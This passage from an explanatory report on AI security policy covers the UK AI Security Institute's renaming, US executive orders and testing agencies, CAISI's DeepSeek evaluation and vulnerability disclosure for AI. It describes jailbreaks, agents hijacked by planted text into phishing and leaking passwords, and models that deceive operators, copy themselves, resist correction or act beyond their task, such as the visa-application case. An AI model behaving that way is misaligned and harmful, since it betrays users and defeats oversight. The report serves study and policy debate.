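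Their work still matters for the misuse framing, because the competition built defences against the kind of automated attack that Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018, but its systems also automate part of such an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt these systems to produce exploits, but argue that they help defenders more because they repair flaws as well as find them. That holds only if the repairs reach users. An attacker who wants to get into the hospital can stop after the third step, with a file that crashes the scan program, and turn it into an exploit. The defenders have to complete all five steps, persuade the program's developers to accept the patch and get every hospital to install it.

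## The UK institute: from AI safety to AI security

The British government set up a body to study AI's dangers, whereas DARPA paid security specialists to build tools with AI. The government staffed the body mainly with AI researchers and invited intelligence officials to advise them. The body has had four names since April 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Critics took that change as a sign that it would neglect harms unrelated to crime or national security.

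### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its aims were closer to industrial policy than to security, as ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in the technology and to adopt safe and reliable models widely.

The aims soon changed. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that AI was improving ever faster, and that this would matter greatly for national security as well as for jobs and government. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair in June. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and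 ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff, and it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers promised in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to keep funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute still needed it. The institute would test advanced models, but it would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

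### Security officials and researchers in 2023

Security officials were involved before the institute existed. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven initial members of its advisory board, three of whom worked in national security. Anne Keast-Butler directed the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the investor Matt Clifford, and a senior doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard.

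The researchers Hogarth hired came from DeepMind, Microsoft and organisations that study AI risk, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. David Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, helped plan the research programme.

The Taskforce's outside partners covered both kinds of risk. ARC Evals, a non-profit, tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Jeff Alstott's team at RAND, which later studied the theft of model weights, also took part. Trail of Bits, the security firm that later came second in DARPA's contest, agreed to study how advanced AI might affect cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led the firm's work and later became one of the institute's main critics. By October, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partners working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by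 AI.

DSIT said it was involving the security agencies because some tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company can check whether its chatbot will explain a published chemistry procedure, but a tester may need to know government secrets to judge whether the answer would help somebody past a difficult step in making a weapon.

### What changed on paper in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). The table compares the letter with the four areas that DSIT had expected the institute's early tests to cover.

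| Area in the 2023 plan | What it included | Kyle's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and disinformation | The main focus, with fraud and child sexual abuse added |
| Societal impacts | Bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects and harm to democracy | Bias and freedom of speech are out, and the rest goes unmentioned |
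| System safety and security | Whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards | No specific mention |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction | A closing passage on risks "from the models themselves" |

The letter also announced a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the team would look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, from any country. He described close collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess which of AI's scientific abilities could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

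The new name doesn't fit the institute's original definitions. In 2023 DSIT used "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack. Under those definitions, a chatbot helping someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem, and a hacker stealing the chatbot is a security problem. The new name instead follows the misuse framing. Kyle used "security" for the first kind of problem, as Avin had in his 2018 lecture slides, where "AI security" meant malicious use.

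Ministers gave inconsistent accounts of how much they were changing. Kyle (2025) said in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the name reflected priorities that the staff had "always focussed on". But in its press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI.

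### What the institute has done since

The institute's publications probably understate its work on misuse, because some of its work with the security agencies is likely to stay secret. Misuse still accounts for much of its best-known work. In 2025 the institute helped to sponsor Gray Swan's contest for attacking AI agents. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary Liz Kendall told reporters (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

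Another cyber evaluation followed Kyle's instruction to test open as well as closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, whereas the maker of a closed model can monitor and block its users. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of leading models of both kinds, and estimated how far the open ones lagged by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

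If a company releases a closed model in January that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a gap of four to seven months means criminals may be able to download a similar model between May and August. Defenders have until then to use the closed model to find and repair their own flaws. The midpoint of the estimated delay has fallen from eight months to five and a half, a drop of about a third. But the ranges overlap, and the newer one rests on two models, so the size of the change is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much more a real attacker could do with these models than without them.

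Loss of control has also stayed on the institute's agenda. In 2023 DSIT suggested tracking whether AI systems could help to build more powerful ones, since this might lead to very rapid progress. Three years later the institute's leaders raised that danger with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

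Some of the institute's other work resembles the "societal impacts" part of the 2023 plan. The institute published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Wikiwand's *AI Security Institute* reports that a conversation with a chatbot could be 50% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and that nearly 10% of people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Persuasion matters to security if a hostile state runs the chatbot, but a study of emotional use is harder to describe as national security research. The institute also maintains Inspect, free software that other countries' institutes and independent testers use to test models.

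### Who runs it

The founding director, Oliver Ilott, came from the prime minister's office. After Ilott's promotion in August 2025, the institute hired Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director, which Transformer first reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont's official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also mentions his leadership during major terrorist incidents. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence.

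Beaumont left within a year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete had become director. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became chief strategy officer. He and de Zoete signed the November letter about loss of control, which is evidence that Beaumont's appointment did not start a lasting move away from safety.

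In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Jade Leung, who helped build the institute's research programme, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Despite its standing with ministers, the institute has not been easy for Parliament to question. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that a House of Commons committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September. The institute then offered a date when members would be away.

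### The fear of a narrower remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, objected as soon as Kyle announced the new name. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, feared that the renamed institute might focus only on a far narrower set of risks. He accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security, but said people also needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He objected most specifically to the exclusion of bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and argued that inaction could turn the public against AI.

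Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the new name as part of a shift towards the priorities of the new US administration. In the same week as the name change, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris. The government said it refused because the text lacked practical detail and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain renamed its institute about four months before the United States renamed its own, so it was not copying that decision, though it may have wanted to please Washington.

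The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of technology, also criticised the decision, but for the opposite reason. Its head of UK and EU policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (ITIF, 2025) that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to help organisations use AI. Bhatti thought the old institute already focused too much on a narrow set of risks.

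When the government announced the new name, Hogarth said the institute had focused on security "from the start", and Kyle said its work "won't change". The record partly supports them. GCHQ's director was advising Hogarth's team two months before the institute opened, and misuse came first in the 2023 plan. But that plan also covered biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and Sunak had promised the institute would examine social harms "like bias and misinformation". Hogarth's Taskforce had also recruited the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of AI's social effects. Security was therefore one of several early concerns, along with bias, which Kyle dropped.

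Birtwistle was right about bias but too pessimistic about the rest, since the institute went on to study persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and loss of control. Kyle said DSIT would deal with bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through its work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI products. That answer became weaker when Burnham abolished DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigned online safety and disinformation to the culture department but did not mention bias in AI.

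### The safety co-option argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, feared instead that security language would help bring unreliable AI into military use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) sets out this argument at length. Khlaaf, who had led the Trail of Bits work for the Taskforce, was by then AI Now's chief AI scientist.

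For a nuclear plant or an aircraft, society first decides, through elected representatives and regulators, how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays below that limit. One common scale grades protective equipment by how often it fails when needed. An emergency valve at level 3, for example, may fail no more than once in every thousand times it is needed. Engineers put the evidence into a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

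Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have kept these words but changed their meanings. "Safety" has come to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks dangerous abilities. A "safety case" may claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating an acceptable probability. "Red-teaming" may mean only provoking a chatbot into bad answers, as it did at DEF CON.

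If officials believe that falling behind China is the greatest danger, they have a reason to accept AI systems that would fail the older tests. An officer who hears that a model has passed its "safety evaluation" may assume that it met military standards, even though nobody tested it for military use. The armed forces could then depend on software that misidentifies targets or that an adversary can corrupt by tampering with its training data. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that lowering standards in the name of national security would weaken it.

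They mention the British institute only briefly, saying its approach resembled that of a Pentagon task force that evaluated what models could do in general. Khlaaf's statement for the AI Now Institute on the renaming made the connection more directly. She took the partnership with defence scientists as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute might investigate the dangers, but warned against superficial checks that would clear systems "before they are ready".

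The published record gives little support to the fear that the institute will approve weapons. Kyle described the work with defence scientists as assessing dangerous scientific abilities, and DSIT had ruled out declaring any system safe. The institute's tests can help to show whether a model that anyone can download might help a terrorist, which a safety engineer's argument that a model is safe for one approved use cannot do. But a model that is useless to terrorists may still be bad at identifying targets, so a defence ministry that relied on the institute's tests to judge a targeting system would be making the mistake Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

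Khlaaf also wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships", and the institute is more open to criticism on this point. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. More importantly, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

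Such dependence can discourage criticism, because a company that dislikes a report could refuse to supply its next model. There is no sign that this has happened, and the institute's leaders told the prime minister that the industry's safety techniques might prove inadequate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think highly of the institute's testing and say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. They want the institute to rely less on early access and do more research on other problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

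### Securitisation

The critics suspect what political scientists call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. On this theory, calling something a security issue is a political act that succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. For example, a government might issue more visas if it treats migration as a labour question, but send in the army if it treats migration as an invasion.

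The British case fits only partly. Kyle recast the institute's work as a matter of national security, which removed bias from its agenda. But the government took no exceptional measures. It created a research team and still relied on companies to cooperate. Burnham came closer to the language of emergency in November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was speaking mainly about AI escaping human control, though, and he proposed an agreement among the G20 countries, which is ordinary diplomacy.

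Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for different ideas of security in official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of documents and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then calculated how closely each pair of terms was associated:

NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

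Here p(x) is the share of windows containing one term, p(y) the share containing the other, and p(x,y) the share containing both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, if two terms each appear in 10% of windows, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

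The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (with a score of 0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar vocabulary for different things. The EU regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States manages it as a system to improve, and China governs it as part of the social order. Governments could therefore sign the same statement on AI safety and still disagree about what it requires.

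Part of the difference may come from the kinds of document Guo and Zhang compared. The EU's AI Act is a product law, so it discusses certificates and health, while an American executive order instructs government agencies. Guo and Zhang also kept some links to important words such as "safety" that their filter would otherwise have removed, which may make those words look more central than they were. Word associations cannot show whether an audience accepted that a threat was real or whether a government took exceptional measures, both of which matter to the theory. Britain was not in the sample, so the study cannot settle whether Kyle securitised the institute's work.

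## The US institute and national security testing

Peter Kyle redirected the British institute with a speech and a letter, while American presidents used executive orders and memoranda to write concern about hostile users and states into official definitions and agencies' duties. Joe Biden built most of this system in 2023 and 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order but kept much of the testing, and in October 2026 he put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy.

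### The dual-use category of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also contained the broad definition of red-teaming, applied the term "dual-use", familiar from export controls, to AI models. According to the text in the Federal Register, a "dual-use foundation model" is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", to the country's economy or to people's health and safety. The order gives three examples of such harm:

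- The model makes it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target.
- It evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The first two examples involve misuse. The third fits the accident framing, since a model can deceive its operators without a human attacker, but Biden's officials put it in the same security category. A model counted even if its maker had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, which makes sense if someone might steal the weights or jailbreak the model.

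Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report on such models. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and what their red teams had found. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote testing guidance, the red-team results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws and whether a model could copy itself.

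The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because nobody can test a model before it exists. The duty to report began at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

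A company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, and an official can check the figure without understanding the model. But computing power is only loosely related to what a model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, and its maker would not have to report it. The order therefore required the commerce secretary to keep the thresholds up to date, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence.

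Biden was also concerned about state adversaries, so he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models that could be used for hacking. But much of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, workers' rights, consumer protection and privacy.

### The institute and the 2024 memorandum

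Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (NIST, 2024). The institute was part of NIST, which develops measurements and voluntary standards and cannot ban products. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised the British taskforce, became the institute's head of AI safety.

The institute soon adopted the misuse framing, publishing draft guidelines in July 2024 on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. An appendix to NIST's second draft applied the guidelines to cyberattacks. The institute also made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that these agreements did not cover other leading developers or provide for the public to see how the tests were done.

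In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that connected the institute with the security agencies. In a fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House described the institute as industry's "primary port of contact" in the government. The memorandum divided the testing as follows.

| Who tests | For which risk | How |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary, unclassified tests, before and after release |
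| AI Security Center at the NSA | Cyberattacks | Rapid classified tests |
| Department of Energy | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified and unclassified tests, including red-teaming |

The institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and the NSA had 120 days to prepare its classified testing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The Department of Energy also had to report to the president each year on nuclear and radiological risks from AI (American Institute of Physics policy newsletter, AIP).

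A nuclear laboratory cannot type classified questions into a company's public chatbot, so the company has to deliver the model to a secure government computer. Somebody could then steal the model from that computer as well. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* lists the secure transfer of models among the Department of Energy's tasks.

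The institute's guidance still had to address the use of AI to harass or impersonate people, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But Biden also told the spy agencies to make intelligence on rivals' operations against American AI companies a top priority, and told officials to give developers the information they needed to protect themselves.

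A month later the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, which included the NSA, the country's largest electronic spy agency, through the Department of Defense; the cybersecurity agency CISA, through the Department of Homeland Security; ten Department of Energy laboratories; and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests together and run joint red-team exercises on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. The institute, part of a civilian standards agency, chaired the taskforce.

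### From safety institute to standards centre

Trump had already won the presidential election when NIST announced TRAINS. He rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, ending the basis for compulsory reporting. On 3 June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by the government's national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, found this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick's meaning is clearer from a speech he gave that evening, in which he said he wanted CAISI to be a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards" (Washington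 AI Network, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

CAISI stayed within NIST and remained the industry's main contact in the government. It was still responsible for unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, voluntary agreements with companies, and leading TRAINS. Lutnick also gave it the new tasks of assessing AI systems from adversary countries, checking them for back doors and foreign influence, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

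The institute's new name no longer included "Safety". Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" left out the evasion of human control, which was the third harm in Biden's definition. He introduced the list with "such as", so CAISI could still study that harm.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed these choices. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk. It also told CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to study Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The plan kept some of the accident framing by calling for research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them.

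Security testing survived partly because it had support in both parties. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie says the institute kept its core mission because legislators, industry and the public supported it. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such oversight, so he had reason to describe the decision as a success. Other reasons are also plausible. The tests were voluntary, so companies had little to gain from abolishing them, and a single contact in Washington was convenient. Democrats and Republicans also didn't have to agree on what counts as a biased answer to support testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. Republicans who regarded work on misinformation as censorship could still want to know whether a chatbot would help a terrorist, or whether China had caught up.

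### The evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, because it came close to the best American models and anyone could download it. On 30 September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

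| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, in which planted text diverts an agent from its task | Agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents running leading American models |
| Jailbreaking with a common technique | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8% |
| Misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
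| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more |
| Cost | One American model reached a similar level of performance for 35% less |
| Downloads | Those of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |

The hijacking tests took place in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The twelvefold difference between DeepSeek's agents and the American ones is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean that they followed 24% and 2% of the planted instructions, or 60% and 5%. The jailbreaking result is more informative because CAISI gave both rates. R1-0528 answered about 94% of malicious requests, and the American models answered about 8%.

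Lutnick said the results showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. The objection about trade rivalry is strongest here. Price has no direct bearing on security, and a finding that American products cost less helps sell them. The Commerce Department promotes American exports and administers controls on sales of advanced technology to China. Lutnick had also asked CAISI to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. CAISI depends on the goodwill of American developers, who can stop submitting their models, but it does not depend on DeepSeek's.

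CAISI's defenders can answer that a weakness matters more when more people are exposed to it. If a hospital chooses DeepSeek's model because it is cheap, the hospital's agent inherits the model's tendency to obey planted instructions, so price and downloads help to estimate the harm. This argument supports counting downloads more than it supports comparing prices. Researchers also don't have to trust CAISI's security results, because DeepSeek published its weights and anyone in any country can run a jailbreaking or hijacking test on the same models to see whether the gap appears.

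The results do not show that DeepSeek was working for the Chinese government. A model may obey an attacker because its maker spent little on safeguards, and any attacker could exploit that weakness. None of the main findings was about a deliberate back door, which Lutnick had named as something to look for. The political answers are better evidence of government influence, because Chinese law restricts what a chatbot may say, but a buyer can learn little from them about whether the model will leak a password.

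A comparison that left out prices would have been harder to dismiss. The British institute's later test of DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones at hacking, which matters to defenders whichever country's models sell best.

### The NSA's part in 2026

By May 2026 more than ten agencies belonged to TRAINS. The newsletter item *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading American companies had agreed to submit models to it before release and that the White House was considering an order requiring approval before any model could be deployed.

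Trump signed a much weaker order on 2 June. It asked for up to 30 days of early access to models, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars the use of its section on model releases to create a compulsory licence. It also creates a category, the "covered frontier model", that can be compared with Biden's.

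| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Harms that matter | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Test | Computing power, as a first filter for reporting | A classified benchmark of hacking ability |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary sets the threshold | The director of the NSA designates the model |
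| What the company must do | Report its plans, security and test results | Nothing, though it may offer early access |

A benchmark of hacking ability measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations, and an efficient model cannot fall below the threshold merely because it took little computation to train. But a company could calculate for itself whether it had passed 10²⁶ operations, and an outsider could make a rough estimate. With a classified benchmark, a company has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold, and outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set it too high or too low.

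The order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury do the main work, and the responsible departments must consult NIST's director, among other officials. CAISI still leads TRAINS and remains the place for unclassified tests, especially of biological and chemical risks, which the new category doesn't cover. The decision on hacking, the risk that worried Washington most in 2026, has moved from NIST, a civilian standards agency, to the NSA, a military intelligence agency.

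The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it has the expertise to recognise a model that is very good at breaking into computers, but also a reason to want one built, even though such a model is a danger to American hospitals. The Congressional Research Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the problems, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

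### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

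The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are responsible for following up the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, and Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biological risks, and "model control and accountability".

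The last item restores something close to the third harm in Biden's definition. The task force's first case, which concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, also fits the accident framing better than the misuse framing. Although the task force is under an intelligence chief, its work has therefore extended beyond spies and hackers.

Clayton is a lawyer, not a career intelligence officer. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term, and had been intelligence director only since that summer. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington, and quotes praise of him as "hyper-competent" and a problem-solver. His experience is relevant to a task force that wants companies to behave responsibly under existing law, because financial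 regulators also depend on firms to disclose bad news promptly.

There is also a case for the office itself, because its holder can see classified reports on foreign AI programmes and on attempts to steal American models, and can ask several agencies to share what they know. Frances Townsend, who advised George W. Bush on homeland security, wrote in a December column for RealClearPolitics, *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), that the force could strengthen national security. Her column is also about competition, which is the fifth step of the argument from state adversaries, where the government needs to reach advanced AI first.

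The first objection is to the breadth of the job. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that Clayton would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. American intelligence agencies work mainly on foreign threats, and the law limits what they may do at home. An incident report from an AI company could contain an American user's private conversations, so people who distrusted Paul Nakasone's place on OpenAI's board have a similar reason to worry. The reports go to a system that the Pentagon is building, and the government has not yet shown what will keep them from being used for surveillance.

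Intelligence work also depends on secrecy. If Clayton concludes from classified evidence that a model is too dangerous or safe enough to release, neither its maker's rivals nor independent researchers can check that conclusion. Someone whose main job is to watch foreign governments may also spend too little time on harms that don't come from abroad, such as a hiring program that rejects older applicants. Ferguson's presence partly addresses this problem, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices.

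Doubts about Clayton's independence came up before he had the AI job. CBS News reported in *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition* that Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee opposed his nomination as intelligence director. The article included a video of him refusing to answer a question about who won the 2020 election. Independence matters because whoever leads AI policy may have to tell the president that a favoured company's model is unsafe, or that a Chinese model is better than he would like.

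## Vulnerability disclosure applied to AI

Computer security has an established process for reporting flaws. In 2018, the Malicious Use of AI report proposed using it for AI systems too, but did not specify what would count as a patch. Researchers and companies have since tried several answers. AI has also strained the original process, because models now find flaws in ordinary software faster than maintainers can repair them.

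### Where each step strains

Suppose a hospital's website has a chatbot that runs on a model rented from an AI company. A nurse trying it at home tells it that she is a doctor, and it recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. If she follows coordinated disclosure, she will have trouble at each step.

People may not agree that this finding is a flaw. The AI company may have trained its model to trust people who say they are doctors, and may regard the answer as an ordinary mistake.

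The nurse could report the problem to the hospital, which wrote the chatbot's instructions, or to the AI company, which trained the model. Other clinics that use the model probably have the same problem. Rival companies' models may have it too, because developers use similar data and methods. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues crafted strings of characters that jailbroke openly available models, and found that the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT.

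An engineer trying to confirm a report that a model recommended a dangerous dose may get a safe answer when repeating the question, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If the dangerous dose appears 5% of the time, the chance of 20 safe answers in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, and the company may have updated the model by then.

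No line of code contains the model's mistake, but the company can train the model on better answers, add a filter or change the instructions. The repair will seldom be complete, as with the failures found at DEF CON in 2023. More training may also make the model refuse harmless questions about medicine.

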